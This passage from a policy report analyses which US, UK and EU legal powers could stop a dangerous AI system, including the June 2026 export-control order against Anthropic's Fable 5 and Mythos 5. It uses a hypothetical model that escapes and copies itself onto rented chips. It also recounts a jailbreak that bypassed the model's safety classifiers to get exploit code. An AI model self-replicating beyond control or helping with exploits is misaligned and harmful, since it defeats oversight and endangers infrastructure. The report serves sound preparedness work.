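The pilot describes what a government would need but does not assess what any particular government has. Two studies looked for gaps in the United States. Wasil and colleagues used three hand-picked scenarios to test the federal government as it stood in 2024. CNAS reviewed the government's institutions in November 2025 and grouped the gaps under three abilities: seeing dangers coming, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. Both studies, like the pilot, treat coordination as a high priority. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Mengesha and colleagues took some of the pilot's candidate actions from Wasil and colleagues' paper.

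Information from companies was a gap in both years. In the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were routinely giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI, early access to their models. CNAS could not tell how much Google and xAI shared. It also reports that lawyers advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the company might be held liable. Laws outside Washington have since filled part of this gap. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026 and the European Union's in August, and New York's follows in January 2027. California's law also protects whistleblowers, but a federal whistleblower bill had stalled when CNAS wrote.

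The shortage of experts has proved harder to fix. CAISI received $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million the year after. CNAS proposed $59.2 million for CAISI, enough for 100 staff, $20 million of contracts, grants and travel, and $5 million of computing power. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI's tasks would cost up to $84 million. Pay is part of the difficulty. The top salary in the relevant budget was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering up to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. In a crisis the government would also need outside specialists within days, but LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that federal hiring typically takes months. In 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better at autonomous cyberattacks than earlier models, IFP judged that the government had been "largely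 unprepared".

Federal response planning for AI has begun, but it has progressed slowly and is still at an early stage. Wasil and colleagues found no AI risks in the National Preparedness Report and wanted a clearer division of work between agencies. CNAS found that the national plan for cyber incidents had gone eight years without a substantive revision. CNAS also proposed a permanent working group under the White House's science office and the National Security Council. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan had told agencies to add AI to their existing incident plans. Ten months later, two federal officials were still "sketching the problem space" in a presentation titled *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

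Officials have made more progress with drills. The federal cybersecurity agency held two AI exercises in 2024, the first with companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, and used the lessons in a guide to sharing information. RAND has since run exercises in which participants play the president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis.

The US government became less able to learn from real incidents for a time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, completed only three major investigations after its creation in 2022, and it couldn't force companies to hand over information. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. CNAS wants a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to subpoena companies.

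Finally, because a new federal regulation usually takes two to three years, CNAS asked officials to write policy playbooks setting out which powers the government already has for each kind of danger. Its examples included the Defense Production Act, whose main powers had lapsed that September, and the laws a president can use after declaring a national emergency. They did not include the is-informed letter, through which the government used export law against Anthropic seven months later.

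## Checking what existing US law already allows

If American officials had to stop a dangerous AI system today, they would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, most of them before the internet was in general use. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) listed these laws in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, which LawAI published in July 2024. They concluded that the government could not track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models without new legislation, but they described 15 existing powers that might allow it to do part of this, including some they thought unlikely to be used.

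Licensing has to cover a whole industry for years, but an emergency order has to reach a single AI system within hours. Many of the 15 powers, such as copyright law and the review of foreign investments, are too slow or too loosely related to the problem. Conditions in federal contracts look more useful, because the government could require every AI company that sells to it to help in a crisis, but officials would have to write those conditions into the contracts beforehand. The remaining options are the Defense Production Act, the law on foreign economic threats, an old section of the Communications Act, and export control law.

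### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has widened it several times since. The president can use it without declaring an emergency. An order only has to promote the "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Official guidance lists cyberattacks among the events that can justify an order, so an escaped AI model that threatened power companies would probably qualify.

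Title I of the Act lets the government issue two kinds of order. One is a priority order, which requires a seller to fill the government's purchase before those of other customers. Federal agencies used this power during Covid-19 to get masks and ventilators made on the government's schedule. In an AI crisis, they could demand computing capacity for their investigators or the time of a security firm's engineers. The Commerce Department's regulations allow a company to refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Bullock and colleagues think the president could override that exemption because it is not in the Act itself, but they cite another lawyer who finds the point unclear.

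The other power, allocation, is closer to a shutdown power. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as the president judges necessary for national defence. Under Commerce Department regulations, one type of allocation order, called a directive, can prohibit a company from using particular services or facilities. On paper, an official could order a cloud company to stop using particular machines.

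In practice this would be a gamble. The best-known use of allocation since the end of the Cold War came in April 2020, when FEMA, the federal disaster agency, reserved scarce masks and gloves for use in the United States and restricted their export. Those goods were in short supply, and the Commerce Department's regulations keep allocation mainly for shortages that priority orders can't fix. The statute also sets a scarcity test, under which the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this test as a condition for using Title I at all, but the Defense Production Act itself applies it only to control of a material's general distribution in the civilian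 market. On either reading, allocation is a poor fit for an escaped model, because the problem isn't a shortage.

Some proposals would stretch Title I much further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could take up so much computing power that private companies had too little left to train frontier models, which would amount to a ban. A literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that its feasibility is contested. Bullock and colleagues discuss a similar scheme that would provide chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, and they call it unprecedentedly aggressive. Neither scheme would affect a copy of a model that was already running.

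The government also can't use the Act to seize the machines. The Act originally allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of at most $10,000, which is small for a large company, although the people responsible can also go to prison for up to a year.

### The survey power behind the 2023 reporting rule

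Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, the department's latest survey of the AI industry dated from 1994.

In October 2023 President Biden used the same power more ambitiously. His executive order required companies to tell the government about their plans to train very large models, the security of the models' weights and the results of safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations).

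Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal. One objection was that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product, but they conceded that an open-ended duty to report went well beyond the earlier surveys. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the argument was never settled.

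The revocation removed the reporting duty but left section 705 in place. A later administration could bring the duty back without Congress, provided the Act is in force. In an emergency, officials could use section 705 to find out who rented a set of machines, but not to have the machines switched off.

### An Act that Congress renews for months at a time

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. The last long renewal ran for six years and ended on 30 September 2025. Congress missed that deadline, so the expiring powers lapsed from October into November.

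Congress has since extended the Act three times, always for less than a year. A law passed in November 2025 revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence act then moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of that report. The third extension, printed in the Congressional Record for 1 September 2026, runs until 11 December 2026. It was part of a government funding law that the president signed the next day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The clause changes only the expiry date, so the powers continue on their old terms.

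Three days before that deadline, the next extension was still uncertain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would fund the government until 19 March 2027. But extending the funding doesn't by itself renew the Defense Production Act, because the September law sets the Act's expiry date in a separate clause. Unless Congress also changes that clause, the powers to issue orders and demand information end on 11 December.

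Four provisions of the Act never expire. One lets companies make voluntary agreements with each other if the government approves, so officials could still arrange cooperation while the rest of the Act has lapsed. Another protects companies from having to pay damages for obeying an order under the Act, which would reassure a cloud company that feared a lawsuit from its customer. But officials can't issue such orders during a lapse.

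A House bill, H.R. 7688, would end the uncertainty by extending the Act to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no matching bill had appeared in the Senate. The bill would also restrict the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The March text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit control of a material's general distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days.

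Most AI incidents would be neither natural disasters nor public health emergencies, so under the bill the president would usually have to declare a national emergency before giving any orders. This requirement is less of an obstacle than it may seem.

### Declared emergencies and foreign threats

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency, but it doesn't define one. A declaration only makes powers in other laws available, and the president has to specify which of them the government will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

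The law that presidents most often invoke in this way is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It was the only or main law behind 65 of 71 emergencies in a 2021 count that Bullock and colleagues cite. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings that involve a foreign country or national. An order can, for example, forbid an American company to rent chips to a particular foreign customer, but it normally cannot cover a deal between two Americans.

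IEEPA also has exceptions for personal communications and for "informational materials". It is unclear whether a model's weights count as either, and if they do, the president may be unable to stop somebody from sending them abroad.

The Biden administration had already applied IEEPA to AI. Its 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who might be training a model for malicious cyber activity. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. The White House relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 instead of declaring a new one. An emergency that presidents keep renewing can save time in a crisis, but the original declaration has to cover the new threat. The 2015 declaration covers malicious activity by people abroad, not an American model that escapes by itself.

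Bullock and colleagues thought IEEPA might even support a partial licensing system, in which American companies would have to pass safety evaluations before selling access to their models abroad. That view now looks harder to defend.

### What the tariff ruling means for AI

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. It held that the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods doesn't include a power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the law's long list of powers never mentions tariffs, and that no earlier president had used it to impose them.

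The justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. They saw no reason to relax the doctrine for emergency laws. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough without the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the dissenters, argued that regulating imports had traditionally included taxing them and that the doctrine didn't apply to foreign affairs.

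The ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for a narrow order under IEEPA. The law expressly allows the president to prohibit certain foreign transactions, so an order barring an American cloud company from serving one foreign customer would have a firm basis in the text. A licensing system for every frontier model would be weaker if, like the tariffs, it relied on the word "regulate".

The same reasoning could undermine bold uses of the Defense Production Act. To allocate something usually means to share it out, and judges who wouldn't read "regulate" to include taxing might not read "allocate" to include switching off. The government could reasonably reply that Congress meant the Act to let presidents give orders to domestic industry, that the allocation power is broadly worded, and that stopping one runaway system would affect the economy far less than taxing most imports. The major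 questions doctrine might then not apply, but the government would still have to persuade the court that "allocate" covers a shutdown. A one-off order therefore has a better chance in court than a permanent scheme, but officials who rely on one should expect a lawsuit.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the usual candidate for an American "internet kill switch". It appears in the United States Code as section 606, the number Bullock and colleagues use. It grants separate powers over radio and wire communications.

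The radio power is easier to invoke. The president can close radio stations or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners, after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency. Congress added the wire power in January 1942. It covers facilities such as telephone exchanges, and would most naturally cover an internet provider's cables. But the president can use it only after proclaiming that there is a war or a threat of war, and it ends no later than six months after the war or threat does.

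The 2024 inventory raised the possibility that the radio power also covers computers and servers, because it mentions "devices" as well as stations. Bullock and colleagues rated its use as unlikely. The wording supports them, because a device counts only if it emits electromagnetic radiation and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, and AI servers are not suitable for navigation. The president could close a mobile phone network under the radio power, but this would hardly affect a model in a data centre connected by cable.

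### Export control in outline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date and doesn't depend on a declared emergency. It lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a particular company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once, so export control is probably the fastest of the compulsory powers. In August 2022 the department used such a letter to stop Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, from selling certain products to China and Russia without a licence.

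Bullock and colleagues correctly expected more controls on AI. The Biden administration later added some model weights to the export control list. The Trump administration withdrew that rule, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic became the first use of export controls to restrict access to a model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Published software is generally exempt from export controls, so the department can't use them to recall a model whose weights anybody can download. Export law has also traditionally not covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

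The table compares the powers and shows how their position has changed since the 2024 inventory.

| Power | Trigger | Whom it binds, and to do what | What it can't do | When it ends | Change since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | The order promotes national defence | Companies must serve the government first | Directly order a shutdown | 11 December 2026, unless renewed | A lapse, then three short renewals |
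| Defense Production Act: allocation | The same, with a scarcity test for the civilian market | Companies may have to divert or withhold services | Clearly apply where nothing is scarce | 11 December 2026, unless renewed | The same, and the tariff ruling weakens broad readings |
| Defense Production Act: information | The government needs facts to administer the Act | Companies must hand over records | Stop a model | 11 December 2026, unless renewed | The 2023 reporting duty is gone |
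| National Emergencies Act | The president declares an emergency | Nobody directly | Give orders without another law | After a year, unless renewed | None |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency with a substantial foreign source | People and companies under US jurisdiction must obey limits on foreign dealings | Reach purely domestic dealings | With the emergency | The Supreme Court ruled out tariffs |
| Section 706: radio | A proclaimed national emergency, among others | Station owners must close or give up control | Reach ordinary servers | When the president decides | None |
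| Section 706: wire | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Network operators must close facilities or give up control | Apply in peacetime without a threat of war | At most six months after the war or threat | None |
| Export control | The Commerce Department requires a licence | Exporters must stop until they have one | Recall published weights | No fixed date | First use against access to a model |

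### An escaped model on rented computers

Suppose an unreleased model has copied itself to several thousand chips in Ohio, which a new customer rented from an American cloud company under a false name. Nothing suggests that anyone abroad is involved. The developer wants the copies removed, but the cloud company is unsure whether it has the right to cut off a paying customer.

Officials could give the developer many orders, but few would help. Under section 705, they could demand the model's test results and the logs from the night it escaped. They could use a priority order to make the developer's engineers work for the government first. With an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department could stop foreigners from using the original model, but this wouldn't affect the copies. Rozenshtein warns that such a control on weights could even shut out foreign employees the company needs to fix the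 problem.

The cloud company can stop the copies. Officials could use section 705 to learn which machines are involved and who paid for them. They might then place a priority order for computing capacity on those specific machines. The company would have to remove the existing customer to fill the order, and the government, as the new tenant, could have the machines wiped. Nobody has tested this approach, and a court could decide that the purchase was a sham. An allocation directive would be more straightforward, but officials would have to treat the episode as a supply shortage.

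That leaves the network operator, which carries the data centre's traffic. Under section 706, the president could order it to disconnect the building, but only after proclaiming war or a threat of war, which would be hard to justify on these facts. The order would also cut off every other customer there, possibly including hospitals, and the copies would keep running inside.

| Power | Developer | Cloud company | Network operator |
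|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Engineers must help | Must supply capacity, perhaps on the affected machines | Must put government work first |
| Allocation | Little use | Possible, but untested | Possible, but untested |
| Section 705 | Must hand over records | Must hand over records | Must hand over records |
| IEEPA | No, without a foreign link | No, without a foreign link | No, without a foreign link |
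| Section 706 | No | Probably not | Only in war or under the threat of war |
| Export control | Can limit foreign access to the original | No, while everything stays in America | No |

The answer changes if investigators discover that a foreign intelligence service rented the chips. The threat then comes partly from abroad and a foreign government is a party to the contract, so the president could use IEEPA to forbid the cloud company from serving that customer. American law thus gives the president a clearer power over a model that spies have stolen than over one that escaped without their help, even if the copies, the machines and the danger are the same. If the model later copied itself to a data centre in Germany, the president could forbid Americans from paying for the machines but would need German help to switch them off.

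The clearest gap is therefore domestic. None of these laws plainly allows an official to order a cloud company to shut down the copies if they are on American machines, there is no foreign link and the company refuses to act.

Ordinary criminal law may fill part of the gap. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious code from hundreds of private computers in the United States. A judge might approve something similar for the machines in Ohio, but a warrant requires probable cause that they are connected to a crime. If a person rented them with a stolen credit card, that connection should be easy to show. If the model rented them that way without anybody's knowledge, prosecutors may struggle to say who committed the crime.

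## How export law was used to shut down two AI models in June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to issue an order that had much the same effect as switching off two of Anthropic's models, keeping them offline for 18 days. Congress did not write export control law or the other laws discussed here for that purpose.

### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its main protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help an attacker. According to Anthropic's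 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company left a margin for error by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak that got around the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding on 11 June during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

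On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. It did neither that afternoon, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

Anthropic had at least four hours' warning by telephone before the letter arrived, although CEPA (2026), a think tank, wrote that there was no warning. An official told reporters for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government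 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Neither side describes any demand before Friday to withdraw the models.

Some later summaries, including one by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the order itself. According to more detailed accounts, the deadline came in the phone call and expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter took effect immediately.

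News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which told Anthropic to apply for a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not formally order a shutdown, and American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

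Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington for talks that weekend, but these had stalled by Tuesday. A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

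### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department normally publishes a new export control as a regulation, but Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which stays private. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters usually concern specific customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

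It could cover foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an engineer from India reads a controlled chip design in San Francisco, the rule treats the design as exported to India. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

It is harder to say what a person receives when they use a model over the internet. In an analysis published three days after the order, Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

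| What counts as the export | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who can reach the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get such answers | It justifies a ban on all use only if the safeguards are too weak |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software |

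Rozenshtein considers model weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. A model's dangerous answers might also qualify, since the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers all remote use.

The letter became public a day later, and its text makes the order harder to defend. It names the models, not their answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. In three published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

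The government could reply that using a model does transfer technology gradually. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

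The two provisions Lutnick cited also fit the case awkwardly. One covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but the concern doesn't obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Britain. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that goes with this provision.

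The remote access bill that the House passed in January, by 369 votes to 22, would remove part of the doubt. Under U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, the department could control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop foreign adversaries from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. Lutnick could not rely on the bill because it was still not law on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

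The bill does not prove that the department lacked this power, because the House may only have wanted to make an existing power explicit. The House's view in 2026 also doesn't determine what Congress meant in 2018. Even if the bill became law, it would not settle whether a model is a controlled item.

No court has ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's legal authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The sceptics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, because those users never see the weights.

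### A grave flaw or a narrow one

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner both sides trusted had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when he refused. Sacks thought Anthropic was inconsistent to call the jailbreak minor after wanting Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon.

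Officials also told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. This is probably the best argument for the order. A weak safeguard matters more on a very dangerous model, and if one simple technique worked, a worse one might follow. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak. It is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials never raised the matter in their talks about Fable 5.

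Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration code. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so treating a narrow one as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the researchers had only asked what defenders normally ask.

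The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak did. If eight other models can write the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that code from attackers. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone it gave the report to, and it doesn't show what a better jailbreak might have unlocked. The government has published no technical evidence.

The two accounts of the refusal are easier to reconcile. Anthropic did repair the flaw in the weeks after the order, with a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But on Friday afternoon, with 90 minutes to act, the company could realistically only withdraw the models or leave them running. Sacks is therefore right that it declined to withdraw them, but he makes a quick repair sound more feasible than it was.

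### The order as an emergency measure

Anthropic shut down the models only about a day after Jassy's call and less than five hours after the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The speed also depended on Anthropic, which ran the models for its customers and obeyed the same evening. A company that refused could have forced the government into court, and a letter to the developer would not have stopped escaped copies like those in the Ohio example.

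The order was imprecise, because it was about foreigners but also cut off Americans. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence. It also denied Anthropic's own foreign employees access to both models for two weeks, while the company was working on a repair. Restricting the model's cybersecurity functions would have fitted the stated worry better, but export law mainly governs who receives a technology, not what an American product may do for American customers.

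The letter gave no reason and set no standard. Officials later told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. That is at least a rough test, but other developers could not know where the line was. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI, the federal testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their work does not seem to have supported the order.

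Anthropic could argue its case by telephone, but it had no hearing and at first received only verbal evidence. It chose to negotiate rather than sue. Its customers had even less say, although they bore much of the burden.

The order harmed defenders and allies, but the harm is hard to measure. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked for the order to be lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so some users could switch to a weaker one. None of these accounts gives the number of flaws that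 went unrepaired, and nobody can say whether the order prevented an attack.

A single case cannot show why the government chose Anthropic. The company was already fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk, and critics suspected that the order was further punishment, which Sacks denied. Within two weeks, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. This request suggests a wider concern about powerful models, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

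The procedure for ending the restrictions was the least developed part. The order had no end date and listed no conditions for lifting it. The letter of 30 June mentions Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

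In July Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily. The next company to get such a call may withdraw its model without waiting for a letter, which would leave no order for a court to review.

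## Emergency powers over AI in the UK, the EU and China

Britain would have to respond to an AI emergency under a general law that Parliament passed in 2004. The European Union has a law written for AI, but it works like ordinary product regulation. China has begun to include AI emergencies in the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. The three differ in what triggers action, who decides, what they can order, how long an order lasts and who reviews it.

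### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary law in an emergency before Parliament has voted on it. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War or terrorism also counts if it threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. The cause of the emergency can be outside the UK.

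An AI system that was shutting down power stations would clearly meet this test, and ministers would not have to prove who or what was behind it. A model that escaped and copied state secrets might not meet it, because it would threaten security without war or terrorism, and perhaps without endangering anyone's welfare.

Ministers must also be satisfied that the emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that new regulations are necessary and urgent, and that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The King then makes the regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

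The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, as long as they are proportionate and deal with the emergency. They can let officials requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, and punish disobedience with up to three months in prison. They can't amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or introduce conscription.

The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as it reasonably can. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time, and the courts can strike them down.

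Suppose the escaped model in the Ohio example had instead copied itself to rented chips in Slough, west of London, and was attacking hospitals. Regulations could order the cloud company to disconnect the machines, override its contract with the customer and let engineers in to cut the power. Britain therefore has a much clearer domestic power than the United States. But if the copies had done nothing yet, ministers would have to argue that serious damage was about to occur, and a court might want more evidence than the escape itself. The Act would be even less useful against a company training a model that might be dangerous next year.

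If a model runs abroad, regulations could only block British networks from connecting to it, which would cut off British users but leave the model running.

No government used Part 2 in the Act's first twenty years. During Covid-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament. In an AI crisis, somebody would still have to write the regulations. The 2004 Act also doesn't require data centres to install shutdown equipment beforehand, as Sobel's amendment would.

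### Gaps before the emergency begins

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience therefore overstated the problem in 2025 when it complained that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, at least where the crisis already threatens lives. Its complaint is more persuasive about the period before lives are threatened, when, according to Whittaker, Britain relies heavily on companies' voluntary commitments.

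In 2026 the centre turned to loss of control. Gruetzemacher cites a paper by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone on gaps in how the British government handles the risk, and another in which Whittlestone and Hobbs analyse loss of control through three conditions. These are misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its operators don't want; corrigibility, or how readily people can correct the system or switch it off; and empowerment, roughly its means of affecting the world.

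These conditions help show where British law is weak. Emergency regulations could reduce a system's empowerment by taking away its machines, but misalignment and corrigibility depend on how the developer builds and tests the system, usually months earlier and in another country. The inspection and testing powers the government proposed in October would begin to address both.

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that by September Hamish Hobbs, the centre's director of AI policy, was calling current safeguards "entirely inadequate". The government had been more cautious in March, when Jarvis told Parliament that it would legislate on AI where there was evidence of serious gaps. He also pointed to a fund of up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems in line with human goals.

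It has also become less clear who in the UK government would lead a response. In July the government abolished the technology department, which had kept the government's register of AI risks. The AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the Cabinet Office now runs overall AI strategy while the business department keeps part of AI policy. More than seven weeks after the change, the government had still not settled where a few of the old department's policy areas would go. The Act lets any senior minister sign emergency regulations, so this doesn't block a response, but night staff at a cloud company could reasonably be unsure whom to call.

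### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to declare an emergency. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the European Commission explains in its guidance. The Commission has four main powers:

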